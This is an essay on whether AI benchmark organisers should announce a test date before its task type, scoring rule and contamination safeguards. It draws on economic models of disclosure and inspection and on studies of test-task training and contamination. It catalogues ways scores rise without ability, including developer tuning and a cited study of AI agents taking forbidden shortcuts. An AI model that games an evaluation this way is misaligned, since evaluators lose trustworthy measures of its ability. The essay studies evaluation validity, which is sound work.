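# Announcing an AI Benchmark's Release Date Before Its Details

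## What an early date tells developers and what it leaves out

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Its organisers sometimes announce when it will appear or run before they publish its task types, scoring rule or protections against leaked questions. First Proof, for example, is a project by research mathematicians who give AI systems problems that they have solved but not yet published. In February 2026 its organisers wrote on their website that details of the next test would follow on 14 March. A blogger repeated the date when introducing *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest essay by team member Kolda, and added that a timeline would come with the details. Early notice can give the people who enter, grade and check a test time to get ready. It can also give developers time to tune their systems to the test they expect,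 which may raise scores more than it improves the systems' abilities.

No known study isolates the effect of announcing a date early on AI benchmark scores, but we can still work out what a date allows people to do and what they cannot do until they know more.

### Five things an organiser can disclose

A date by itself mostly helps people plan. Developers can assign staff, reserve computing time and judge whether a model still in training will be ready. That judgement is easier if the organiser also gives an eligibility cut-off, the day by which a model must be publicly available or a team must hand over its system. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives 28 May 2026 as the cut-off for the project's second test. Graders can keep days free. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof*, a participant's account, describes experts gathering at one site for two days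 of marking, which nobody could arrange without a date. People who verify results independently of the organiser and developers can run models already on sale through older tests to record how they performed before any new question became public.

A benchmark's task type is the kind of problem it sets and the form those problems take. A developer who knows the task type can collect or write similar problems and train on them. Graders can tell whether the work falls within their expertise, and a checker can assemble new problems of the same type to see whether a system's score holds up. Organisers can publish the task type while keeping every question secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did so in July 2026. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first three tasks, while its *AI Technology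 Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) promises tests on sequestered data that developers never receive.

Sample questions also show developers the length, difficulty and layout of the test questions. Developers use them partly for debugging. In *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models, Lambert cites a finding that mismatched formatting can cut a model's score from 60% to nearly zero, even though its ability hasn't changed. Developers can also use the samples as templates for thousands of similar questions. Graders can practise on them and settle disagreements about standards before the real answers arrive, and checkers can search the literature for solutions that the organisers missed. Older evaluations included this stage in their schedules. NIST's *OpenSAT 2019* (2018), a plan for a test of speech technology, scheduled practice data for 29 March 2019 and the test data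 for 17 June, about eleven weeks later.

Developers can learn how to raise a system's score from the scoring rule, which covers how answers turn into a score, including penalties, time limits and cost limits. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a system should always guess, and if the time limit is long, it should use all of it. According to Lambert, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 6 to 15 points higher in reruns of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line, with time limits three to five times longer. It also matters whether a program can apply the rule. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, point out that the answers in FrontierMath, a mostly private set of expert mathematics problems, are integers or symbolic expressions. A computer can therefore grade them, so developers can use problems of that form in reinforcement learning, where a system practises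 and receives a reward for each right answer. *First Proof* requires proofs, which human experts have to read, and its graders needed the rule to distinguish proofs with small errors from those that need major revision. A checker who has the rule and the published answers can score them again.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a system's training data or in sources it can look up, and a contamination safeguard is any measure that keeps them from reaching developers or training data before the test. Examples include a private test set, which the organiser withholds from the public and uses for the official score, and zero data retention, under which a model provider does not store the questions that testers send to its model. Developers who learn of a retention requirement early enough can offer access on those terms, though a dishonest developer can also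 look for ways around it. Graders learn what they must not do, such as pasting a problem into a chatbot. Checkers probably benefit most, because they have little other evidence. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) urges developers to disclose how far their training data overlap with the tests they report, noting that most publish no such figures and that outsiders cannot measure the overlap directly without access to the data. With a published safeguard, checkers can at least consider whether a leak was possible. For example, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues disclosed that, although they had opted out of data sharing during their trial runs, Google still kept the questions for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

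### How a score can rise without the ability

Contamination is the best-known way to inflate a benchmark score. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take forbidden shortcuts, notes that a model may train on the test questions, on paraphrases that a search for matching text will miss, or on other datasets derived from the benchmark. A developer can also query a hidden test repeatedly and learn from the scores, without any question entering the training data. Careful developers screen their training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Keeping a test's questions secret stops developers from deliberately training on them, but it also makes this check impossible.

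Test-task training is training on material of the same type as the test, but not on the test's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) introduced the idea and says that it is not malpractice. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, which is different from answering exam questions, so developers have good reason to train it for that task too. Some add question-and-answer material to the early stages of training. Others do so less directly, by trying several mixtures of training data and keeping the one that produces the best scores on well-known benchmarks. This distorts comparisons between models, because if one has practised more than another, the gap between their scores reflects practice as well as ability.

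Overfitting can be hard to distinguish from contamination. ARC-AGI is a series of tests made of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. Its first two editions used coloured grids, with a private set to determine the official score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, argues that a system can overfit even a private set if it closely resembles the public one. As evidence, the organisers describe a model that used the correct ARC colour codes in its reasoning, although their prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours.

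Developers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its harness to one test, which is called harness tuning. A harness is software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory and may call it many times. People disagree about whether the resulting score should be credited to the model. In August 2026, The Decoder reported, OpenAI argued over ARC-AGI-3, the newest edition, that every benchmark measures the technical set-up along with the model. The organisers replied that they use one standard set-up, without settings specific to any provider, to keep the comparison fair.

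Best-of-many reporting needs no improvement at all. A developer tests many versions of a system and publishes only the highest score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, set out why this misleads. Suppose N versions receive scores s₁ to s_N, each a mixture of true skill and luck. Then

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

whenever N is at least 2 and the scores vary: the expected best score exceeds the expected score of any one version. If the versions are identical and the luck follows a normal distribution, the better of two lands on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of ten lands 1.54 above it. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models.

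Finally, a developer can time a model's release around the benchmark. A model rushed out before an eligibility cut-off may place ahead of a rival's better model that comes out a week later, too late to qualify. The first model's ability is real, but it ranks higher only because of the release dates. A developer can also release a model after sample questions have been published, which gives the questions time to enter the model's training data. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) raises that possibility for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two OpenAI models that came out after the sample games of ARC-AGI-3 were public. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI chose the dates for this purpose.

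These methods need different amounts of information.

| Method | With a date alone | With the task type | With the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Not possible, unless the new test reuses old questions | Not possible, with the same exception | Possible |
| Test-task training | Only on a guess at the task | Possible | Possible, with closer imitations |
| Harness tuning | Only general improvements | Possible | Possible, down to single questions |
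| Best-of-many reporting | Developers can build versions but not rank them for this test | They can rank them on a substitute test | They can rank them on the test itself |
| Timing a release | Possible | Possible | Possible, and the questions may enter training |

### Why a date is seldom all that developers know

According to the table, a developer who has only a date can do little beyond timing a release. Few developers are in that position, because most organisers have earlier work they can study. When First Proof named 14 March, it had already published ten questions in its February paper, from fields such as algebraic topology, stochastic analysis and numerical linear algebra, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. It had also promised a second set "of the same nature". A developer could infer that the next test would ask for complete proofs of unpublished results that had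 come up in mathematicians' own work, and could start practising on such problems at once. The rules were harder to guess, since Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues had not yet settled on a grading scheme. First Proof's *Second Batch Announcement* (2026) supplied many of the missing details: one attempt per question, proofs of up to eight pages, a four-step grading scale and a deadline of 14 April for teams that wanted to take part.

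The organisers' research is another clue. One geometry problem in the second test was analogous to one its author had already solved in print, and three of the four systems solved it by adapting the published proof. They did this during the test, without knowing the question in advance. But a developer who learned the contributors' names early could have collected their papers and trained on them.

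Organisers can make guessing at a benchmark's contents less useful. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) provides 25 sample games that show the format but deliberately leave out much of what the private games require, so tuning a system to the samples is partly misdirected.

### The case for planning and the case against notice

The argument that an early date helps runs as follows.

1. A credible test depends on slow work by people whom the organiser does not employ. First Proof's opening round had no funding and no formal grading, and its organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. After the second round Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding, Harvard FAS reported. That round used 30 referees, whom the organisers confirmed only after several rounds of invitations.
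2. These people can commit to a date before they know the details. A referee can set aside two days in June without having seen the grading scale.
3. Organisers often know the date before they have settled the rules. If they wait until everything is ready, everyone gets less notice.
4. A date alone gives developers little to tune to, because test-task training requires the task type and contamination requires the questions.

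Organisers should publish the date as soon as they have it and the rest when it is ready. Supporters can point to the long record of scheduled public tests at DARPA, the US military's research agency, although entrants in those tests knew the task as well as the date. An abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) says that DARPA had organised most of its speech and language research around shared tests since 1987. The agency began them to guard against fraud, but they also sped up communication between researchers and made the field easier to enter.

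The opposing argument starts from the developers.

1. A high score on a well-known test is valuable to a company. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, relates the critics' charge that benchmarks reward gaming, and cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.
2. Developers have the means to tune. Lambert estimates that AI companies work to raise their scores on about 50 priority tests. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a news report of September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on the simulated tasks in which models practise.
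3. Developers can infer much of the task type from the organiser's earlier tests and stated aims.
4. A date turns this guess into a project with a deadline. Staff know how many weeks they have and when the model must be ready, and a longer notice allows more tuning.
5. Nobody outside the company can subtract the tuning afterwards. As Lambert notes, companies do not disclose which public tests they tuned for and which they left alone.

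On this view a score from a pre-announced test overstates ability, and it does so by a different amount for each developer.

A post on the blog kuber.studio, written days after the release of OpenAI's GPT Astra, puts the complaint more bluntly: "A fixed, famous target and eight weeks of runway is a solved pelican." The pelican is a popular informal test in which a model writes code that draws the bird riding a bicycle. The blogger argues that a test a company can perfect on a schedule measures preparation rather than capability. The eight weeks are the gap between one model release and the next, and the task was public throughout, so the complaint applies to a date-only announcement only to the extent that developers can guess what is coming. The blogger concedes in the same post that nobody can teach to a test that hasn't been written yet.

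## Formal models of when to reveal a test

Both sides of the argument over early notice claim that people prepare differently when they know more about a coming test. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this for students, banks, loan applicants and inspected firms. None of their models covers AI benchmarks or a tester who announces only a date. In some models, the tester decides whether to reveal what the test covers or how performance determines the verdict. In others, the tester decides whether to inspect on dates that everyone knows in advance. A date-only announcement reveals the timing and withholds the rest, so we need both kinds of model to analyse it.

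### Revealing the content

A common complaint about school exams is that teachers and students concentrate on the exam and ignore everything else. Some people reply that learning the examined material is better than learning nothing. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) works out when each side is right by comparing exams with traffic police.

Suppose a road is Z miles long and the police have G patrols, each of which can watch one mile. A driver gains V from speeding along a mile and pays a fine K if a patrol is there. If the police keep the patrols' positions secret, the driver faces a G/Z chance of a fine on every mile, and obeys the limit when

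K × G/Z ≥ V.

When this condition holds, drivers obey the limit on the whole road if the patrol positions are secret, but only on the G patrolled miles if they are published. When it fails, drivers speed everywhere under secrecy, so the police do better to publish, provided that the fine is larger than V, because drivers will then slow down for the patrols. For example, suppose a 100-mile road has 10 patrols and drivers value speeding at $20 a mile. With a $300 fine, the expected penalty under secrecy is $30 a mile, so drivers obey on all 100 miles, compared with 10 if the positions are published. With a $100 fine, the expected penalty is $10 a mile, so drivers obey on no miles under secrecy and still obey on 10 under publication.

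In an exam, topics correspond to miles, questions to patrols, and the effort of learning a topic to V. If any topic might come up, students who learn easily will study the whole syllabus, but those who find learning hard will give up. Lazear therefore recommends telling students who find learning hard exactly what the exam requires.

An organiser who is thinking of publishing a benchmark's task type therefore has to ask what developers would work on otherwise. A large company that already works on mathematics, programming and science resembles the student who learns easily, and naming one task may narrow its effort. Naming a neglected task may instead attract effort, as NIST may have done by naming image-analysis tasks that few developers would have chosen on their own. But the analogy leaves out the main worry about benchmarks, which is that developers can raise a score without getting better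 at what it is meant to measure. In Lazear's model, drivers really do slow down where they expect a patrol, and students can raise their marks only by learning the announced topic. The harm from disclosure is that they neglect everything else.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) does allow for gaming. A bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one, and it knows what the risky asset would be worth in a financial crisis. It would always like to buy the risky asset, but society gains only if the crisis value is high enough. The regulator has only a rough estimate of that value, from its own model. It passes any bank that holds the safe asset, and it passes a bank that holds the risky one if the estimate reaches a pass mark. A bank that fails has to switch to the safe asset and bears a cost c, such as a fall in its share price.

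If u is the bank's gain from holding the risky asset and p is its chance of passing, it buys the asset when

p × u ≥ (1 − p) × c.

With u = 1 and c = 2, for example, it needs a chance of at least two in three. If the regulator reveals its estimate before the bank chooses, the chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the bank buys every risky asset that scores well in the regulator's model, including those the bank knows to be bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to rely on its own knowledge, since a better asset is more likely to pass. It then gives up the worst assets, but it may also give up some that society would like it to hold, for fear of failing.

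Which effect is larger depends on the pass mark. If the mark is fixed and the bank is very cautious, the regulator does better to reveal its estimate. If the regulator can choose the mark, Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy always beats full disclosure, because the regulator can lower the mark until the bank stops avoiding good assets. Partial disclosure is sometimes better still. For example, the regulator can reveal only whether its estimate is above some cutoff, which warns the bank off the doubtful assets. In the *Journal of Finance* version, Leitner and Williams (2023) write that some disclosure can help when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital does little damage. And if one pass mark has to serve very different banks, full disclosure can beat secrecy, because no single mark gives all of them the right incentive.

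The benchmark counterpart of a worthwhile risky asset is a real improvement that the scoring rule might not reward. A developer could train its system to reason for hours about one problem, but if the organiser hasn't published the time limit, the work may not raise the system's score, and the developer may put it off. The organiser could respond by setting a generous limit, much as the regulator lowers the pass mark. However, most benchmarks rank systems instead of passing or failing them, so there is no mark to lower, and the entrants range from small academic teams to the largest companies. The proof that secrecy is better requires a pass mark that can be adjusted to suit everyone tested, so it is weak support for hiding a leaderboard's scoring rule.

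Leitner and Williams also discuss partial disclosure. The US Federal Reserve, which at the time published only part of its stress-test models, had begun to show how they worked on hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warn that banks could crowd into portfolios that resemble the examples, because they can predict the results for those but not for others. Sample questions could have the same effect on a benchmark, with every developer practising on close copies of the same few samples and neglecting the rest of what the test covers.

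Secrecy works only as long as the people on the other side stay ignorant, and they usually try to find out. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a lender that uses a rule f to approve or refuse loans. Applicants can alter their details at a cost, for instance by opening more credit cards, and the lender sets a stricter rule because it expects them to. If the lender publishes the rule, applicants know exactly how far they have to move. If it doesn't, they look at which of their acquaintances got loans and form a guess, f̂, about the rule. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

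price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

The first term is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the true rule. A positive price means the lender would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

Let E be the group of applicants who receive a different decision because of the secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever E's share of all applicants is more than twice err(f, f). Secrecy can accidentally correct only those decisions that the lender would have got wrong with an open rule, and their share cannot exceed err(f, f). If E's share is more than twice that, most of the changed decisions must be worse. E can also be much larger than the group on whom f and f̂ initially disagree. Applicants who adjust their details stop just where they think the boundary lies, so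 a small error about its position can cause many of them to be rejected.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending company. When each applicant could learn from only a few past decisions, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 past decisions, it still raised the rate by about 4 points. Roughly half of the qualified applicants with little information would have got a loan under an open rule but did not get one under a secret rule. One of them would have got the loan with her true details, but most of her contacts had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was rejected. The applications are real, but the researchers simulated the applicants' responses and used the platform's own risk scores to measure who deserved a loan, so the percentages are best read as a sign that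 the loss can be large.

The lender suffers because it sets its bar for applicants who know the rule, then keeps the rule from them. A benchmark organiser would repeat the mistake by making a test harder on the assumption that everyone will tune for it, while hiding the details they need to tune. Unequal access to information seems a more likely problem for a benchmark. Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy hurt people with few contacts most. Similarly, a company whose staff know the question writers may learn a good deal about an unpublished scoring rule while a small team learns nothing, so the scores would partly reflect personal contacts.

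### Fixing the date

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, ask whether a regulator should inspect a firm on known dates or at random. At any moment, the firm's product is either high or low quality. Effort makes quality more likely to rise and less likely to fall, but it costs the firm money and outsiders can't see it. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. An inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the true quality to everyone. The regulator commits in advance to an inspection schedule, which may include random dates.

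The firm makes a full effort at time t only if the next inspection, at time T, is close enough to matter:

E[e^(−(r + λ)(T − t))] ≥ q.

Here r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is the speed at which quality changes, and q is larger when effort costs more. The left side is the weight the firm gives to the next inspection, averaged over its possible dates. The weight shrinks as the inspection gets further away, because distant income matters less and today's quality may not last until then.

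With fixed dates, the weight is lowest the day after an inspection and highest the day before one. The firm is tempted to relax after each visit and make a show of effort before the next, which Varas and colleagues call window dressing. To keep the firm working right after a visit, the regulator has to inspect so often that the incentive is stronger than necessary for the rest of the cycle. If an inspection is equally likely on any day, the weight never changes, so there is no such excess. If r + λ is 1 per year and q is 0.5, fixed inspections can be at most 8.3 months apart, while random ones can average a year apart.

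This calculation assumes that the regulator inspects only to keep the firm honest. The regulator may also want the information, for instance to steer children towards better schools. Random visits are poor at supplying it because some come soon after the previous one, when quality has hardly had time to change. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are best when information is the main purpose. When both purposes matter, it can be best to leave a gap after each inspection, after which the next may come at any time. Cheaper inspections strengthen the case for fixed dates, while random ones make more sense when the firm's effort is expensive. The same reasoning fits what teachers do. Surprise quizzes suit material that students could cram with little lasting benefit, while scheduled exams suit material that takes sustained study, particularly when students and teachers will rely on the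 result.

Most benchmark organisers are like the regulator who wants information. They are trying to find out how good AI systems are, and they have little power to make developers work harder. An announced date suits that regulator in this model, where a firm can do well in an inspection only by having high quality on the day, since last-minute effort either improves the product or achieves nothing. Benchmark organisers can't be sure that this holds for them, and a fixed date provides less information if developers can raise the score without improving the system.

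Even as a way to encourage effort, random inspection is not always cheapest. In a related economic model, somebody works on a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown, and an inspection reveals whether that person has slacked at any earlier point. Work makes a breakthrough more likely at any moment, by an amount λ_G, and slacking makes a breakdown more likely, by an amount λ_B. Regular inspections cost least when

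λ_G > λ_B,

and random ones cost least when λ_B is larger. The reason lies in how long the slacker expects to last. A researcher who slacks delays the discovery that would end the project, and so will probably still be there when a distant inspection comes round. A known date is therefore a real threat, and the inspector often saves the expense because an honest researcher has finished by then. A guard who slacks brings the accident closer and may be gone before a distant inspection, so only the chance of an early visit has much effect.

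Training a new AI model looks more like the researcher's work than the guard's, which again favours regular dates. But this result assumes that slacking leaves traces that later work cannot remove. If a burst of work just before the inspection can hide them, people cram for the known date, and random inspections work better once the traces fade fast enough. The same problem arises if a few weeks of targeted tuning can give a mediocre system the score of a good one.

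Honest reporting also strengthens the case for regular dates. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) show that when a firm can report its own lapses, an inspector obtains the most compliance by inspecting on a regular cycle and suspending it while the firm admits to a lapse. For AI, the closest equivalent to this self-reporting would be for developers to disclose training-data overlap, as Zhang and colleagues want.

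There is some field evidence that people exploit predictable visits. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes an experiment on enforcing a ban on selling hake, a fish, in which inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one. Mystery shoppers checked how vendors responded. Hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement. In markets with predictable visits, the share of vendors who froze their fish, another way to evade enforcement, rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second, which suggests that they were learning the schedule. Vendors also knew exactly what the inspectors were looking for, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond if they knew only the date.

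The same worry appears in AI policy, though so far without a formal model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses outside reviews of AI developers' internal systems and practices. It warns that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave, so that reviewers no longer see ordinary conditions. It lists unannounced spot checks among the alternatives and suggests that reviewers could combine several approaches. A benchmark organiser can fairly easily spot-check models that are already on sale, because it doesn't need the developer's help, but it can't spot-check unreleased systems or those that the developer has to set up and hand over.

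### A worked example

The content models by Lazear, by Leitner and Williams, and by Ghalme and colleagues leave out the date, and the timing model by Varas and colleagues leaves out guesses about content. A small illustrative example, with invented numbers, can combine the two.

A developer decides how to spend the weeks before a benchmark. General work raises its score by a = 1 point a week, whatever the benchmark contains and whenever it runs. Targeted tuning raises the score by g = 3 points a week, but only if two things go right. The developer must guess the task type correctly, which happens with probability p, and the tuned version must be the one in service on test day, which happens with probability q. If either goes wrong, the tuning adds nothing. The developer therefore tunes when

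p × q × g > a.

Developers replace their models several times a year, so a version they tune for a test with an unknown date may well be out of service, or not yet released, when the test arrives. Let q be 0.25 without a date and 1 with one. The table shows the expected gain from a week of tuning, which is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 1 point.

| Developer's knowledge of the task type | Date unknown (q = 0.25) | Date known (q = 1) |
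|---|---|---|
| Poor guess (p = 0.1) | 0.075, so general work | 0.3, so general work |
| Even chance of being right (p = 0.5) | 0.375, so general work | 1.5, so tuning |
| Published by the organiser (p = 1) | 0.75, so general work | 3, so tuning |

With these numbers, announcing the date makes a developer switch from general work to tuning only if its chance p of guessing the task correctly is above 1/3. A developer with an even chance would therefore switch. Below 1/3, an organiser can publish the date without causing any tuning.

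Publishing the task type without a date also leaves the developer with less than general work offers, at 0.75 points a week. Because the example multiplies the probabilities for the date and the task type, knowing one makes learning the other more valuable. Learning the date adds 0.225 points a week to the expected gain of a developer with a poor guess at the task type, and 2.25 points to that of a developer who knows it.

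Developers could be fairly sure what would be on First Proof's second test, so p was probably much closer to 1 than to 0.1. An organiser who plans to change the task type between editions can announce the date early with less risk, if the new task is harder for developers to guess.

The example also shows how tuning can make a score a worse measure of ability. Suppose eight weeks of general work adds 8 points to a developer's score, all reflecting greater ability. A developer that knows the date and has an even chance of guessing right will tune instead. It gains 24 points if it guesses right and none if it guesses wrong, an average of 12, but its system doesn't become more able in either case. Its expected score is 4 points higher than if it had done general work, while its ability is 8 points lower. Two equally good developers that guess differently could finish 24 points apart.

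### Relaxing the assumptions

Tuning for one version often remains useful after the next one replaces it, although the example assumes that it is lost. A developer who collects practice problems can use them again to train every later model, so q is close to 1 with or without an announced date. With an even chance of guessing right, that developer would already be tuning. An announcement changes the decision only if it lifts q above a/(p × g). For the same developer this threshold is two-thirds, so if q is 0.7 without a date, the date makes no difference. Training data carry over from one model to the next, but harness settings that suit one model may be useless for its successor. An early date is therefore likely to encourage harness tuning more than test-task training.

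An announced date may also leave q below 1, because organisers postpone tests and developers miss their own release dates. Varas and colleagues assume a regulator bound by its schedule, but few benchmark organisers are bound in the same way. If developers have seen earlier dates slip, they will trust a new one less. That weakens the incentive to tune but also makes the date less useful to a referee who needs to keep two days free.

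Competition changes the result more. The developer in the example wants to raise its average score, but a company may care mainly about coming first. Suppose five equally good developers enter and only first place counts. If all of them do general work, each has a one-in-five chance of winning. If one of them tunes instead, it wins when its guess is right and its tuned version is in service, and loses otherwise. Tuning therefore improves its chances when p × q is greater than 0.2. With a known date, a developer who has a 30% chance of guessing the task will tune, even though this lowers its average score. A developer who is more than 80% sure of the task will tune even without a date. Competition thus makes an early date more dangerous when developers have only a vague idea of the task, and less important when they are almost certain of it.

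The other four developers may do the same. If all five tune on the same correct guess, the ranking doesn't change, but every score overstates ability. This does little harm to a reader who wants to know which system is best, but it badly misleads one who wants to know whether AI can do the task at all. If the five make different guesses, the ranking depends partly on luck.

Neither the example nor the formal models include graders or outside checkers. Each model has a tester and one or more tested parties, and the tester reads the result without help, even if imprecisely. If a benchmark relies on human referees, advance notice could make the scores more accurate by bringing in more referees, even while tuning makes them less accurate. The models therefore leave out most of the case for announcing a date early and cannot show that doing so does more harm than good.

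The most doubtful assumption is that tuning adds no ability. For some benchmarks, developers practise the very skill the organiser wants to see. If mathematicians want systems that can write correct proofs, a system that has practised writing proofs has made progress. Let v be the share of the tuned gain that is real ability. If the organiser has published the task type, a week of tuning adds 3 × v points of ability and a week of general work adds 1, so tuning adds more when v is above one-third. If the developer has only an even chance of guessing the task type, tuning adds 1.5 × v points on average, so v has to be above two-thirds.

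An organiser who believes v is high and has already named a date should therefore publish the task type as well, as Lazear would do for students who find learning hard. This would also make the comparison between systems fairer, because all developers would at least have the same opportunity to practise. If v is low, the organiser should withhold the task type, or change it often enough that old practice no longer helps. The right policy depends on g and v, which only experiments can measure.

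## Experiments on how much tuning raises a score

Researchers have partly measured how many points tuning adds to a score, and how much of that gain is real ability, by comparing AI models with more or less exposure to a test. None of these studies varied how long developers had to prepare, so their results show how much knowing something about a test raises a score when developers have had time to use that knowledge.

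### Knowing the task type

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. They used two benchmarks prominent between 2022 and 2024, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and GSM8K (word problems in school arithmetic). They compared models trained before and after November 2023 because developers' technical reports began around then to mention practices that may count as test-task training.

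Some models had used far more computing power than others, so the researchers allowed for this with the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, c is the level below which models can only guess, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, and ε is noise. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computing power. The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

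The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained much more, and some that had scored no better than chance improved by more than ten points. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher afterwards, so the gap didn't close merely because every model had reached the maximum score.

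Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so this comparison can't prove that practice caused the lead. A second, more convincing experiment used only older models. The researchers copied each model and trained the copy on one pass through the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers gave both groups further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. These results are the best available estimates of what a developer gains from knowing the task type, although they come from models of 2023 or earlier, and the researchers had plenty of suitable practice material.

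Much of the MMLU gain was skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Evaluators don't normally show models the list of possible answers on ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) or HellaSwag (a common-sense test). They check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In that form, older and newer models differed by about a point or less. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the answer options from MMLU made the newer models' lead almost disappear. If newer models had memorised leaked questions, they should have led in both forms. The newer models didn't know noticeably more about the subjects, so the share of the MMLU gain that counts as real ability (v in the illustrative decision rule) was probably low. It may be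 higher on GSM8K, because practising word problems can teach a model to solve them.

Equal practice also changed the ranking of model families. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models scored higher than Meta's Llama 2 models at every level of computing power, and the Pythia models, which had probably been trained on the least practice material, did no better than guessing. After it, all three families followed nearly the same curve. The improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size. Choosing between these families by their original scores would largely have meant choosing the one with the most practice.

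Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before testing them, but there may be no practice material for a new type of task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for separate material by using reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself, starting from a single example. Afterwards, models' rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, agreed much more closely, which supports the idea that unequal familiarity distorts rankings. The experiment doesn't measure what developers could gain before a release, because the models practised on the same questions used in the final evaluation.

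*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides some evidence against widespread tuning. It places models and benchmarks on a common scale of capability and difficulty. If developers were tuning heavily, their models should look more capable on the benchmarks they optimise for than on the rest, but the study found no statistically significant difference. This result is hard to interpret because companies rarely say which benchmarks they tune for, so researchers may sort them wrongly. If every company tuned for a benchmark to the same extent, the benchmark could also just appear easier. The finding does count against the idea that tuning makes some developers' models look far better than they are on the benchmarks the researchers classed as targets.

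### Knowing an older test's questions

To find out how much a model's score depends on a test's published questions, researchers can write a new set of questions that match the old ones as closely as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. Other people solved the new problems independently, and the team removed any on which the answers differed. The team also removed some problems so that the answers to both sets would be numbers of similar size.

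The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the team ran several checks. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models trained before GSM8K appeared also scored about the same on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, but the leading models of 2024 showed hardly any. Even models with a large gap could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to lose more (Spearman r² = 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorised them. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of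 ways to detect contamination, cautions that the gap could also come from imperfect matching between the two tests or from overfitting to GSM8K's surface conventions. The checks with human solvers make it unlikely that the new problems were harder, but they can't rule out the other explanations.

The 8-point gap is much smaller than the 22 points that older models gained on GSM8K when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained them on similar problems. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, but there is good reason to expect a smaller gap. A model trained on arithmetic word problems will do well on both GSM8K and its twin, so the gap between them leaves out most of the benefit of that training. An organiser who replaces every question but keeps the task type may therefore remove the smaller of the two advantages.

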